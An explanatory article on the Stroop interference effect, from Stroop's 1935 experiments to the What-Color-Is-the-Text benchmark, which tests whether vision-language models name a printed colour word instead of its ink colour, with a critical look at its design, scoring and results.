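# The Stroop test applied to large language models: embedded distractors, interference and hallucination-like errors

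## The Stroop task, and what changes when a language model takes it

The Stroop task is a psychological test of selective attention, the ability to respond to one feature while ignoring another. A person sees the word RED printed in blue ink and has to say "blue". Almost everyone can do this, but slowly, because the word interferes. Psychologists call this delay the Stroop effect, after John Ridley Stroop, who published the classic experiments in 1935. In *Half a Century of Research on the Stroop Effect*, MacLeod (1991) counted more than 700 articles on it.

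Since 2025, researchers have given versions of the Stroop task to language models, which take in text and generate more of it piece by piece, and to vision-language models, which also take in images. They want to find out whether a competing word in the input causes wrong answers, and whether these errors resemble hallucination, in which a model produces fluent statements that the input does not support. Any comparison with people depends on what the human experiments measured.

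### Stroop's experiments

In *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions*, Stroop (1935) used the colours red, blue, green, brown and purple. He printed sheets of colour words in a ten-by-ten grid. He never printed a word in the colour it named, and he printed it equally often in each of the other four.

In Stroop's first experiment, 70 undergraduates read colour words aloud. They took 41.0 seconds for a sheet printed in black and 43.3 seconds for a sheet in conflicting colours, a difference that Stroop judged unreliable. In the second experiment, 100 students named the ink colours instead of reading the words, and for comparison they named the colours of solid squares arranged in the same order. They took 63.3 seconds for the squares and 110.3 seconds for the words, which is 74 percent longer. MacLeod repeated both experiments half a century later and found nearly the same pattern.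 Reading took 41.2 seconds in black and 41.6 seconds in conflicting colours, while naming colours took 59.8 seconds for the squares and 102.3 seconds for the words.

Stroop told the students to correct their mistakes as they went, so a corrected mistake only added to a student's time. For each mistake left uncorrected, he added twice the average time per word. On the conflicting sheets, 59 percent of the students left mistakes uncorrected, averaging 2.6 in 200 responses. Across the whole group, that is less than one uncorrected mistake per hundred responses. The conflict therefore mostly slows people down, and they still nearly always reach the right answer.

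In a third, less well-known experiment, 32 students spent eight days practising naming the ink colour of conflicting colour words. Their time for 50 words fell from 49.6 to 32.8 seconds, but their reading slowed. Reading 50 words in conflicting inks took 19.4 seconds before the practice and 34.8 seconds after it, then fell to 22.0 seconds a day later. Colours can therefore disturb reading, which psychologists now call the reverse Stroop effect, but in this experiment the effect took days of practice to produce and mostly faded within a day.

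### Congruent, incongruent and neutral items

Later versions of the task show one item at a time and use three types of item. An item is congruent if the word names its own ink colour (RED in red), incongruent if the word names another colour (RED in blue), and neutral if it contains no colour word (TABLE or a row of Xs in blue). Stroop had no congruent items, though MacLeod had heard people credit him with them.

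Interference is the loss of speed or accuracy on incongruent items compared with some baseline, and the choice of baseline changes the number. Take the results that Dalrymple-Alford published in 1972, as MacLeod reports them. People named the ink of an incongruent colour word 131 milliseconds more slowly than the ink of an unrelated word. They named the ink of a congruent word 63 milliseconds faster than that of the unrelated word, a gain known as facilitation. And a row of Xs was 65 milliseconds faster than the unrelated word. The same incongruent items therefore give three different sizes of interference:

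| Baseline | Interference on incongruent items |
|---|---|
| Unrelated word | 131 ms |
| Congruent colour word | 131 + 63 = 194 ms |
| Row of Xs | 131 + 65 = 196 ms |

Facilitation also disappears when the Xs are the baseline. A report that says only "interference was 190 milliseconds" doesn't show whether the conflicting word caused the whole gap or whether matching words account for part of it by speeding up responses. In *Reclaiming the Stroop Effect Back From Control to Input-Driven Attention and Perception*, Algom and Chajut (2019) define the Stroop effect as incongruent minus congruent time, which equals interference (incongruent minus neutral) plus facilitation (neutral minus congruent). They object that most of the studies they criticise lack the neutral items needed to separate the two.

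Congruent items have a further weakness as a baseline. Someone who accidentally reads the word instead of naming the colour still gives the right answer, so the error goes undetected. In *Interdimensional interference in the Stroop effect*, MacLeod and MacDonald suspect that facilitation comes largely from these accidental readings, which are faster than colour naming. In support, they cite their own experiments with bilinguals, in which RED in red ink sped up the answer "red" but ROUGE in red ink slowed it down. The two words mean the same, but only RED gives the correct response when read aloud. Similarly, a language model that ignored ink colour and read out every word would score 100 percent on congruent items and zero on incongruent ones, so a high congruent score is no evidence that a model can name colours.

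### Why words disturb colours more than colours disturb words

Two findings count against the old, intuitive race explanation, in which the word interferes because people read faster than they name colours. If speed alone caused the interference, showing the colour early should let it interfere with reading, but Glaser and Glaser found that a colour patch shown 400 milliseconds before the word had no effect. Dunbar and MacLeod printed the words upside down and backwards, which made reading slower than colour naming, and the words still interfered with colour naming just as much.

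Most psychologists instead explained the interference by practice. Literate adults have read far more words than they have named colours, so reading takes little effort and something has to hold it back. *On the Control of Automatic Processes* (Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland, 1990) presents a small neural network to show how this could work. It has one pathway for ink colour and one for words, and both end at the same response units. Each unit sums its weighted inputs into a net input *n* and takes the activation 1/(1 + e^(−n)), an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and nearly flat at the ends. Two "task demand" units carry the instruction. Switching on the one for colour naming moves the middle units of the colour pathway to the steep part of the curve, where they respond strongly to input, while the middle units of the word pathway stay on the flat part and respond weakly.

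The pathway for the ignored task stays weakly active, and how active it is depends on training. The network practised word reading about ten times as often as colour naming, so its word connections grew stronger. When the task is colour naming, the word RED sends 2.63 to its middle unit, which starts from −4. The net input is −1.37 and the activation is about 0.20. When the task is word reading, an ignored red ink sends only 2.20, for an activation of 0.14. The word pathway also has stronger connections from the middle units to the response units, so the unwanted word slows the answer, while the unwanted colour has very little effect. The interference comes from unequal practice alone, since the training set contained no conflicting items.

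The best evidence for this view comes from an experiment in which MacLeod and Dunbar taught people to call arbitrary shapes by colour names. At first, the ink colour interfered with shape naming, but the shapes did not affect colour naming. After 20 days of practice, the pattern had reversed. Cohen and colleagues take this to mean that automaticity is a matter of degree, because colour naming behaves as an automatic process when it competes with a barely learned task but as an effortful one when it competes with reading.

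Algom and Chajut argue that the stimuli, not top-down control, explain the Stroop effect. In the usual materials, the words are easier to tell apart than the ink colours, and they say the feature that is easier to tell apart intrudes on the other. Stroop's own baselines are consistent with this. Without conflicting words or colours, his students read 100 black words in 41 seconds but took 63 seconds to name the colours of 100 squares. When experimenters adjusted fonts and hues until words and colours were equally easy to tell apart, the effect collapsed. When they made the colours easier, the effect reversed, although the words stayed perfectly legible throughout. Across 35 published results, the baseline advantage of words over colours correlated at 0.78 with the size of the Stroop effect.

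That correlation is weaker support than it looks, because heavy practice would also make reading faster at baseline, so both accounts predict it. The experiments with adjusted fonts are much stronger evidence, since changing the typeface doesn't change how much practice people have had at reading. But the shape-naming study changed practice without changing the stimuli, and it also reversed the interference. The results with upside-down words are also hard to reconcile with a pure stimulus account, because the words still disturbed colour naming after they had become harder to process than the colours. Practice and the properties of the stimulus probably both affect interference.

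Both explanations have an obvious counterpart in a vision-language model. The model is trained on an enormous amount of text, and a word in large, crisp letters may be a stronger signal than the color it is printed in. A list of errors on one set of images can't distinguish between these explanations, so researchers would need to vary the size and contrast of the lettering while keeping the model fixed, or vary the training while keeping the images fixed.

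### What stands in for reaction time

There is normally no reaction time to report when a language model takes the Stroop task. The model does about the same amount of computation for each token (the word or piece of a word it outputs in one step) whether the item is easy or hard, and the delay before its reply mostly reflects hardware, server load and the length of the text. A model that writes out its reasoning first may write more on harder items, which is roughly analogous to hesitation.

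Researchers mostly fall back on accuracy, which is a less sensitive measure. Scored by uncorrected errors alone, Stroop's students would have got about 99.8 percent of the squares and 99.2 percent of the conflicting words right, so one of the largest effects in psychology would have appeared as a difference of about 0.6 percentage points. Unlike a model that answers in one word, though, the students could correct their mistakes. The distracting word may still have influenced a model that scores perfectly, and a drop in accuracy is a more severe failure than the ordinary human effect.

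The type of error is also informative. If a model answers "red" when shown RED in blue ink, it has given the distracting word in place of the colour, which is a word intrusion. If it answers "green", something else went wrong, perhaps poor colour recognition. The share of errors that are intrusions needs to be compared with chance, because with four possible colours, a random wrong answer matches the distracting word one time in three.

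Token probabilities are the closest substitute for reaction time. Before a model outputs a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Suppose "blue" gets 0.95 for a neutral item and 0.60 for RED in blue ink, with "red" at 0.30. The most probable answer is correct both times, so accuracy is unchanged, but its lead over the alternatives is much smaller for the second item. Outsiders cannot get these probabilities for many commercial models. Substitutes for reaction time were in use before language models. Cohen and colleagues counted the processing cycles their network needed to reach a response and converted them to milliseconds by fitting them to human data.

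### How the colour, the word and the instruction get in

A model can receive colour only as pixels or as a text description. Vision-language models commonly use a network called an image encoder, which cuts the picture into small squares, often 14 or 16 pixels wide, and turns each square into a list of numbers. Another layer converts these lists into image tokens, which have the format the language model uses for text and are placed in one sequence with the prompt's tokens. The same image tokens carry both the hue of the word RED and the shapes of its letters. These models have no hand-built colour and word pathways like those in Cohen and colleagues' model.

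When the Stroop task is presented as a text description ("the word RED, printed in blue"), the description already names the ink colour, so the model doesn't have to turn a hue into a word while the printed word competes with it, which is the step people find difficult. It only has to choose between two words according to their roles in the sentence. A model may well get this wrong, but the human asymmetry between reading words and naming colours is no reason to expect that.

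A language model also receives the instruction "name the ink colour" in the same token sequence as the item, whereas Stroop's students knew what to do before they turned the sheet over. The instruction's wording and position can therefore affect the model's answer, as can whether it is typed or drawn into the picture.

Inside the model, an operation called self-attention moves information between tokens. Each token has a query vector *q*, and every token it can draw on has a key vector *k* and a value vector *v*. The weight on each of those tokens is e^(q·k/√d), where *d* is the number of entries in *q*, divided by the sum of all such terms. The token then takes in the weighted sum of the values. The model runs many of these operations in parallel in each of its dozens of layers. The same rule applies to information about the word and the ink. Despite its name, self-attention has no built-in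 part that holds the goal "colour" and suppresses everything else. Training may produce something that works that way, but only experiments on a given model can show whether it has.

### Three kinds of distractor

A distractor is content in the input that the task does not need and that may pull the answer away from the correct one. Distractors differ a good deal in strength. In 1964 Klein had people name four ink colours, red, green, yellow and blue, and varied the words printed in them. Naming the colours with no words took about 44 seconds per card. MacLeod gives the time that each set of words added:

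| Words on the card | Added time |
|---|---|
| red, green, yellow, blue | 37.5 s |
| tan, purple, gray, black | 18 s |
| fire, grass, lemon, sky | 15.5 s |
| put, heart, take, friend | 12 s |
| sol, helot, eft, abjure | 7.5 s |
| unpronounceable letter strings | 5 s |

Words that name another possible answer interfere by far the most. Colour names that were not among the possible answers interfere less than half as much. Monsell, Taylor and Murphy attribute this gradient to how strongly each word activates a wrong response. In a test of a model, using a rival answer as the distractor makes word intrusions countable, because the predicted wrong answer appears in the input. It also makes "hallucination" a doubtful label for the error, because a model that wrongly answers "red" has reported the word in the picture instead of its colour.

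Irrelevant material, such as the word "heart" in green ink, still slows responses but does not suggest a particular wrong answer. Algom and Chajut would not call this a Stroop stimulus, since the word neither agrees nor conflicts with the colour. An unneeded sentence in an arithmetic problem is similar, provided that it does not contain a number that the model might wrongly use. The experimenter can compare accuracy with and without the sentence, but has no particular wrong answer to look for.

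A familiar association interferes through what the person or model has learned. Klein's "lemon" is a mild case, and pictures give clearer ones. *The Stroop Effect Occurs at Multiple Points Along a Cascade of Control* (Banich, 2019) describes experiments in which people saw a red frog, with a red car as the neutral item because cars come in many colours. The predictable wrong answer is "green", which appears nowhere in the picture. In a study that MacLeod reviews, practice with coloured words did not carry over to oddly coloured objects, which is some evidence that this is a separate kind of interference in people. If a vision-language model calls the red frog green, it has reported a colour that is absent from the image, which makes the comparison with hallucination much easier to defend.

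## How the What-Color-Is-the-Text benchmark is built and scored

Each item in the What-Color-Is-the-Text benchmark (WCIT) is a picture of a colour word in conflicting ink, and a vision-language model has to name the ink colour. *What Color Is the Text?* (2025) compares Standard Stroop, in which the picture contains only the coloured word and the question is typed separately, with Embedded Stroop, in which the question is also drawn into the picture. Zhao, Huang and colleagues first posted the paper in November 2025. The current version covers 16 models, with the commercial ones tested in April and May 2026.

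The paper's main claim is that models answer with the word instead of the ink color far more often when the question is inside the picture. Judging this claim requires knowing what else changes when the question moves into the picture and which answers count as right or wrong.

### From a list of colour names to 400 pairs

WCIT uses 59 colours, compared with Stroop's five. Zhao and colleagues started from a website that lists named colours with their RGB values, three numbers from 0 to 255 for the amounts of red, green and blue light. They removed compound names such as "Cadmium Red", which contain another colour term and would make answers ambiguous. They also wanted to remove colours that would vanish against the white background, such as Ivory (255, 255, 240), or look the same as the black question text, such as Licorice (27, 18, 18).

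The benchmark uses CIEDE2000, a standard formula from colour science, to measure how different two colours look. Subtracting RGB values is a poor measure, because the same numerical step can be obvious in one part of the colour range and invisible in another. CIEDE2000 first converts each colour to three coordinates that follow human vision more closely: lightness, a position between green and red, and a position between blue and yellow. It then calculates the differences in lightness, chroma (how vivid the colour is) and hue, and scales each one to match how sensitive people are to it in that part of the colour range. Finally, it squares the scaled differences, adds them together with a correction for the interaction of chroma and hue, and takes the square root. A larger number means the two colours look more different.

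Zhao and colleagues sorted the colours by their distance from white and dropped those below the median. They then did the same for black, which left the 59 colours. The cut is relative, so it doesn't guarantee that the letters are easy to read. Pure yellow (255, 255, 0), for example, is hard to read on a white page, but it survived because its vividness adds to its CIEDE2000 distance from white.

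The resulting palette includes only four of the eleven basic English colour terms (red, green, yellow and orange), so blue, brown, pink, purple and grey are never the correct answer. It does include names such as glaucous, gamboge, icterine and verdigris, which few people could match to a colour. Many of the other names are also everyday nouns (pear, camel, cherry, salmon, smoke), which are probably weaker distractors than "red" or "green".

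Each item needs two colours, one for the word and one for the ink. With 59 colours there are 59 × 58 = 3,422 ordered pairs. Zhao and colleagues ranked them by CIEDE2000 distance and sampled 200 "hard" pairs between the lower quartile and the median, and 200 "easy" pairs between the median and the upper quartile. Leaving out the most similar quarter removed pairs like Carmine and Cherry, two reds in the palette that are nearly indistinguishable. They also left out the most different quarter, so the easy pairs are not the easiest available.

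In a "hard" pair, therefore, the word names a colour that looks fairly similar to the ink. This affects the scoring, because a model that misjudges the ink and names a neighbouring colour is more likely to name the word's colour by accident on a hard pair than on an easy one.

### The same item in three conditions

In one of the paper's examples, the word "Bronze" appears in denim ink, a greyish blue (RGB 111, 143, 175). The Embedded Stroop image is a white square of 400 by 400 pixels containing the question "What color is the text?" in black 24-point Arial, and the word "Bronze" in denim. The typed prompt is "Please answer the question in the picture." The correct answer is "denim", and "bronze" would be a word intrusion.

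For Standard Stroop, Zhao and colleagues remove the question from the image and leave the coloured word. The typed prompt is now "What color is the text?"

In the control condition, a neutral word replaces the colour word, so the model might see "Lamp" in denim ink. A language model generated the 100 neutral words, which include "exit", "village" and "screw". If a model can't name denim ink even when the word is "Lamp", its failure on "Bronze" doesn't prove interference. WCIT has no congruent items, such as "Bronze" in bronze ink, so interference can only mean worse performance than on neutral words.

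The question is worded the same way in the Embedded and Standard conditions, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference in results to moving the question into the image. But this also changes the task, because in the Standard condition a model can answer without reading anything in the image. In the Embedded condition it has to read the image to find the question, then stop treating what it reads as relevant when it gets to "Bronze". A person who had to read a sentence aloud and then name the ink color of its last word would face a similar problem.

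The phrase "the text" is also less clear in the Embedded condition. A Standard image contains one piece of text, while an Embedded image contains two, and most of the letters are black. "Black" would be a defensible answer, though it counts as an error. Zhao and colleagues argue that the low rate of word intrusions in the Standard condition shows that models understand the question, but it shows this only for images with one piece of text. Still, the ambiguity alone would lead models to answer "black" rather than "bronze", so it can't directly explain word intrusions.

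Moving a question into the picture can also change a model's performance when no colour word competes with the answer. *Cure or Poison?* (2025) tested this on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. Accuracy rose by 4 to 5 percent for Qwen2.5-VL and fell for LLaVA-1.5. Models evidently differ in how well they follow instructions drawn as pixels, and this could account for part of the difference between Embedded and Standard Stroop. To measure that part, one would compare neutral words with the question in the picture to neutral words with the question typed. This comparison isn't possible with WCIT because it has only one neutral control.

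### Sentences added to the prompt

Zhao and colleagues also add distracting sentences to the typed prompt. This is a separate manipulation from embedding the question, and they cross the two, so that each added sentence occurs with the question in the picture and with the question typed. They number the prompts as templates 1 to 3. For "Bronze" in denim ink, the typed text is as follows:

| Template | Question in the picture (Embedded) | Question typed (Standard) |
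|---|---|---|
| 1: no added sentence | Please answer the question in the picture. | What color is the text? |
| 2: irrelevant colour | A blanket is [a third colour]. Please answer the question in the picture. | A blanket is [a third colour]. What color is the text? |
| 3: the word's colour | A statue is bronze. Please answer the question in the picture. | A statue is bronze. What color is the text? |

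The blanket's colour is neither bronze nor denim. Template 2 is meant to test whether any irrelevant mention of a colour interferes with the answer. Template 3 is meant to test whether repeating the wrong answer outside the picture makes the model more likely to give it.

The scoring makes templates 2 and 3 harder to interpret than template 1. If a model answers "bronze" under template 3, it may have taken the word from the picture or from the sentence about the statue, and both count as the same error. Under template 2, a model that repeats the colour of the blanket has plainly been influenced by the distractor, but its answer is grouped with every other wrong colour. It would have been easy to count the answers that match the blanket separately. Template 1 has neither problem and gives the cleanest comparison between Embedded and Standard Stroop.

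### Flipped and masked words

The other variants keep the question in the picture but make the lettering harder to read. Illegible lettering should make a model answer "bronze" less often if the error comes from reading the word, but it shouldn't help much if the model is mistaking the ink for bronze.

Zhao and colleagues flip the text in three ways: they mirror it left to right, mirror it top to bottom, or reverse the order of its characters, which turns "Bronze" into "eznorB". Flipping doesn't change the ink colour or the amount of ink, so a fall in word intrusions is good evidence that reading caused them. If the intrusions persist, the result is ambiguous, because the model may have read the flipped word. Zhao and colleagues show a reasoning trace in which Gemini-3-Flash-Thinking, a Google model that writes out intermediate steps, reads the flipped word and then gives the wrong colour.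 People can also read distorted lettering, as Dunbar and MacLeod found with upside-down and backward words.

The masked variants obscure 25, 50 or 75 percent of the word with solid blocks, asterisks or underscores. Comparing the three levels shows whether intrusions decline step by step as the letters disappear. Using three kinds of mask guards against the quirks of any one, since a row of asterisks might affect a model for reasons unrelated to legibility. Most words remain guessable at 25 percent, so some intrusions are to be expected at that level.

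Each item has 15 versions: Embedded, Standard, control, three flipped and nine masked. With three templates and 400 colour pairs, a full run produces 18,000 answers per model.

### Accuracy, SHR, OER and SIR

Every answer falls into one of three categories. Let *N* be the number of items, *A* the number of answers that name the ink colour, *W* the number that give the word, and *O* the number of all remaining answers, so that *A* + *W* + *O* = *N*. The four measures are:

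- Accuracy = *A* / *N*
- Stroop Hallucination Rate (SHR) = *W* / *N*
- Other Error Rate (OER) = *O* / *N*
- Stroop Interference Ratio (SIR) = SHR / (SHR + OER) = *W* / (*W* + *O*)

The first three always add up to 100 percent. SHR is the share of all answers that are word intrusions, and SIR is the share of errors that are word intrusions. Gemma-3-12B, a Google model that anyone can download, gave these answers to the 200 hard pairs under template 1:

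| | Embedded Stroop | Standard Stroop |
|---|---|---|
| Ink colour (accuracy) | 4 (2.0%) | 16 (8.0%) |
| Distracting word (SHR) | 157 (78.5%) | 20 (10.0%) |
| Anything else (OER) | 39 (19.5%) | 164 (82.0%) |
| SIR | 157 / 196 = 80.1% | 20 / 184 = 10.9% |

The model gets nearly everything wrong in both conditions, but it makes different errors. When the question is in the picture, it makes 137 more word intrusions and 125 fewer other errors, and gives only 12 fewer correct answers. On balance, the word mostly replaced answers that would have been wrong anyway. Accuracy drops by six percentage points, which misses most of this change. A reader who looked only at SHR might think the model could name these colours without the word's interference.

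SIR does not reflect how many errors a model makes. A model that answered 199 items correctly and gave the word instead of the color on the last one would have an SIR of 100 percent. The ratio is therefore only informative alongside accuracy or SHR.

### Matching free text to 59 names

The models answer in free text, without a list of options. A program converts each answer to lower case and searches it for the colour names in the palette and some accepted aliases. When two names overlap, it takes the longer one, so "goldenrod" does not count as "gold". When an answer mentions several colours, the first one counts. An answer without a recognised name, such as "I cannot determine", is scored as an "other" error.

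"Blue" is a reasonable description of denim ink, but the program counts it as an other error, just as it would "green". To answer correctly, a model has to produce the word "denim" unprompted, whereas a word intrusion only requires it to copy the word in the image. OER therefore includes both failures to see the colour and failures to guess which name for it the benchmark accepts.

The rule about the first colour can also misclassify correct answers. As stated, it would count the correct reply "The word says bronze, but the ink is denim" as a word intrusion. The examples that Zhao and colleagues print do not fully settle how the program handles such sentences. They list "The text reads BLUE in red ink" as containing no recognised colour, although "red" is in the palette. They also list "navy" as a correct answer, although it is not one of the 59 colours.

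Rescoring with a stricter program that accepts only exact palette names, not aliases, lowered SHR by 1 to 3 percentage points. The ranking of the models stayed the same, and all the statistically significant comparisons remained significant. Generous matching of the distracting word therefore does not explain the high intrusion rates. The check does not help the model that answers "blue", because the stricter program rejects that answer too.

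### Chance level and the permutation test

Some answers will match the distracting word by chance. Zhao and colleagues put the chance level for SIR at about 1.7 percent, or one in 59, which is far below the one in three of a four-colour test and is an advantage of the large palette. But this figure assumes that a model spreads its answers evenly over 59 names it has never been shown, and real models use some names more than others. For example, a model that calls every warm colour "orange" will match the distracting word on warm-coloured text whenever that word is "Orange", while a model that always answers "blue" will never match it.

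The permutation test replaces this assumption with the model's actual answers. It takes the 200 answers that one model gave in one condition, keeps each answer with its ink colour, and shuffles the distracting words among the items, so that the answer to "Bronze" in denim might now be paired with "Pear". It then computes SIR again. Repeating this 5,000 times gives the distribution of SIR values to expect from this model if its errors were unrelated to the word in each image. These values lie between 0 and 3 percent. If the real SIR is far outside this distribution, chance is a poor explanation for it.

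Zhao and colleagues ran the test on 64 conditions: 16 models, two levels of difficulty, and the Embedded and Standard versions. (Their full results tables list only 15 models.) With 64 tests, about three would give p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance. They therefore applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results to 5 percent. After the correction, 56 of the 64 conditions had an SIR significantly above chance.

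Even if all 32 Embedded conditions were significant, that number means at least 24 of the 32 Standard conditions were too. Most models therefore give the distracting word more often than chance even when the question is typed, so the number alone does not show that embedding the question has a special effect. The evidence for that effect is the size of the difference between the two conditions.

The shuffling should break only the link between the answer and the word, but it also breaks the resemblance between the word's colour and the ink, which hard pairs have by design. A model that never read the word but often named a colour similar to the ink could therefore match the word more often than in the shuffled data, and this would count as interference.

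With 75 percent of the word masked, DeepSeek-VL2, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was still scored as answering with the word on 1.5 percent of hard pairs and none of the easy ones, whichever mask was used. Accidental matches between similar colours would produce this pattern. Three items in 200 are far too few to explain an SHR like Gemma's 78.5 percent, but they could account for much of the effect in Standard conditions where SHR is only 2 or 3 percent.

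The control images could have measured these accidental matches directly. For "Lamp" in denim ink, this would mean counting how often the model says "bronze", the colour word that "Lamp" replaced. Zhao and colleagues write that the Stroop effect is best measured by the rise in SHR from the control to the Embedded condition, but their tables leave the control's SHR blank.

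## What the What-Color-Is-the-Text results show

Moving the question into the picture raises the share of word intrusions for all 15 models in Zhao and colleagues' results tables. The table below shows eight of these models under template 1, which adds no sentence to the prompt. Each percentage is based on 200 answers, so one answer equals half a percentage point.

| Model | SHR, hard pairs (Embedded / Standard) | SHR, easy pairs (Embedded / Standard) | Accuracy, hard pairs (Embedded / Standard / neutral word) |
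|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0 / 13.5 | 4.5 / 0.0 | 7.0 / 7.5 / 7.5 |
| GPT-4o | 47.0 / 12.5 | 8.0 / 0.0 | 7.5 / 7.5 / 6.5 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Thinking | 14.0 / 8.0 | 0.5 / 0.0 | 8.5 / 11.5 / 9.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 53.0 / 34.5 | 47.0 / 16.5 | 5.5 / 7.0 / 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 62.5 / 3.5 | 70.5 / 14.5 | 5.5 / 7.5 / 7.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 51.0 / 2.0 | 44.5 / 0.0 | 7.0 / 7.5 / 7.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 66.5 / 11.0 | 66.5 / 10.5 | 3.5 / 9.0 / 7.5 |
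| Qianfan-VL-8B | 83.5 / 11.0 | 80.5 / 5.0 | 2.0 / 7.0 / 7.5 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gives the distracting word on 27 hard pairs when the question is in the typed prompt and on 50 when it is in the picture. The count rises from 25 to 94 for the older GPT-4o and from 22 to 167 for Qianfan-VL-8B, a small model that anyone can download. Gemini-3-Flash-Thinking has the smallest gap of the 15 models, at six percentage points.

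Difficulty affects some models much more than others. Five of the six models that Zhao and colleagues class as proprietary rarely answer with the word on easy pairs. Their SHR averages 3.6 percent on those pairs and 23.6 percent on hard pairs, where the word names a colour fairly close to the ink. The sixth, Qwen3-VL-Plus, has a high SHR on both. Difficulty makes little difference for the nine open-weight models, which average 58.3 percent on easy pairs and 63.8 percent on hard ones.

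### The added sentences, and one model that collapses

The distracting sentences in templates 2 and 3 usually change the SHR very little, even when they repeat the wrong answer. On hard pairs, GPT-4o has an SHR of 47.0 percent with no added sentence, 52.0 percent with a sentence that mentions an irrelevant colour and 52.5 percent with one that repeats the distracting word. DeepSeek-VL2 stays at 62.5 percent in all three conditions. Apparently, a colour name affects the models much less in a typed remark about a statue than in the picture.

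Kimi-VL, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is the exception. Its SHR on hard pairs falls from 67.0 percent under template 1 to 1.5 percent under templates 2 and 3. Its accuracy is also close to zero, so the fall doesn't show resistance to the distractor. Under template 3 the model names the ink on none of the 200 hard pairs, and 98.5 percent of its answers are other errors. It can't be repeating the colour in the added sentence, since under template 3 that would count as a word intrusion. Accuracy is also zero under template 3 when the question is typed, but it is 7.0 percent on the easy pairs. The added sentence, which is about a statue, is unlikely to stop the model naming colours on one set of pictures but not on another. A fault in the run or replies without a colour name seem more likely, and the raw answers would settle the question.

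Template 3 also raises GPT-5.2's accuracy on easy pairs, from 11.0 to 20.5 percent with the question in the picture and from 12.0 to 22.0 percent with neutral words. This is odd because the added sentence names the wrong colour. An unusual colour name in the prompt may make the model more likely to use unusual names, though template 2 also mentions a colour and leaves accuracy at 11.5 percent.

### When the word is hard to read

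The flipped words, whose letters are in reverse order, partly make up for WCIT's lack of a second neutral control. On easy pairs, DeepSeek-VL2 gives the ink color on 2.5 percent of the normal Embedded images and the word on 70.5 percent. When the words are flipped, it never gives the word, and it gives the ink color on 10.5 percent of images, the same as its accuracy with a neutral word.

So DeepSeek-VL2 can find a question in a picture, follow it and work out which piece of text it refers to. This largely answers two worries about the Embedded condition, that models follow drawn instructions badly and that they take "the text" to mean the black question. Both worries are even weaker for Qianfan-VL-8B, which answers with the distracting word on 83.5 percent of hard pairs and with the ink on 2.0 percent, so at most 14.5 percent of its answers could have been "black". With flipped words, its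 SHR drops to between 1.0 and 1.5 percent.

Flipping the word lowers SHR less consistently for models that read distorted text well. GPT-4o's SHR on hard pairs falls from 47.0 percent to 28.0 percent when the word is mirrored left to right, 4.0 percent when it is upside down and 2.0 percent when its letters run backwards. Gemini-3-Flash-Thinking's SHR rises from 14.0 percent on normal words to 27.5 percent on mirrored words, 17.5 percent on upside-down words and 23.0 percent on words with their letters reversed.

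A likely reason is that the model treats a distorted word as a puzzle, works out the word in its reasoning, and then reports that word instead of the ink colour. In the first version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues found that masking some letters unexpectedly increased word intrusions for GPT-5, GPT-4o and xAI's Grok-4. They similarly suspected that the models were treating the picture as a fill-in-the-blank exercise, though they also considered that the unmasked images might resemble training data.

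In the current version, masking lowers SHR for most models, and more masking lowers it further. With solid blocks over 25, 50 and 75 percent of the word, GPT-4o's SHR on hard pairs falls from 47.0 percent to 17.5, 8.0 and 3.0 percent. This is good evidence that the letters cause the errors. DeepSeek-VL2's SHR drops much faster, from 62.5 to 6.5 percent at the lightest masking, although a person could still guess most of the words.

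Such a steep drop suggests that DeepSeek-VL2 depends more on a clean string of letters that it can copy than on the idea of a colour. CLIP, an older kind of model, offers only a loose parallel because it scores how well a caption fits an image and doesn't generate answers or follow instructions. In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026), CLIP matched a picture of the invented word "zarp" to "zarp" as if it were a colour, which shows that a printed word can determine the match without meaning anything. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) reports that CLIP favoured the written colour name however the experimenters worded the question.

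Zhao and colleagues also print several reasoning traces. In one, Gemini-3-Flash-Thinking starts with the appearance of the word "Fawn" but soon takes fawn to be its colour. In another, it identifies a masked item as a Stroop trick and still gets it wrong. The first version of the paper has a more useful example, in which GLM4v-Thinking names the ink colour correctly early on but gives the word as its final answer, so at least this error did not come from misreading the colour. But these are selected examples, and a written trace may not reflect the computation that produced the answer.

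### What such low accuracy can show

Accuracy on hard pairs is about 7.5 percent for most models, with neutral words as well as with colour words and a typed question. A model that names only 15 inks in 200 correctly has little room to get worse, so accuracy is a poor measure of interference here, and the evidence has to come mainly from the kinds of error the models make.

The palette explains much of this. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara et al., 2025) asked models to name each of 957 plain colour patches 100 times. Just 21 terms made up 67.7 percent of the answers. For more specific names, the models mostly added a word for lightness, as in "light blue", and seldom used a separate name such as "crimson". A model that names colours this way would get most of WCIT's 59 names wrong even if it saw every colour perfectly.

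Zhao and colleagues tested this with colour patches that contained no text. Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma-3-4B and InternVL3.5-8B all scored below 12 percent on the 59 colours. On the 11 basic colours, Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-4B scored between 91 and 100 percent, so they can evidently distinguish basic colours such as blue and brown.

InternVL3.5-8B scored only 18.2 percent on the basic patches, or two in eleven, but 90.9 percent when the same colours appeared as coloured text. Zhao and colleagues infer that the model has weak vision and relies on text. This is hard to reconcile with Gomez-Villa and colleagues' finding that the earlier InternVL2.5 agreed with human naming on 94.2 percent of 111 typical colours. The newer model may be worse, but a problem with the prompt or the scoring of the patches is just as plausible.

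The number of correct answers also barely changes. DeepSeek-VL2 gets 15 hard items right in the Standard condition, 15 with neutral words and 15 with each kind of flipped word. Across the nine masked versions it gets 14 or 15. If these were lucky guesses, the count would typically vary by three or four either way. The model probably gets the same items right each time, the ones whose ink colour has an ordinary name. Red, green, yellow and orange are four of the 59 colours, so an even sample of 200 items would include about 14 in those colours.

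GPT-4o answers 15 hard items correctly in both the Standard and Embedded conditions, though its word intrusions rise from 25 to 94. If the 15 are the same items, none of the extra intrusions replaced a correct answer. As with Gemma-3-12B, the word mostly replaced answers that would have been scored as wrong anyway. By contrast, InternVL3.5-8B drops from 18 correct answers to 7, and Qianfan-VL-8B from 14 to 4, so for these two models the word does displace colours they can name.

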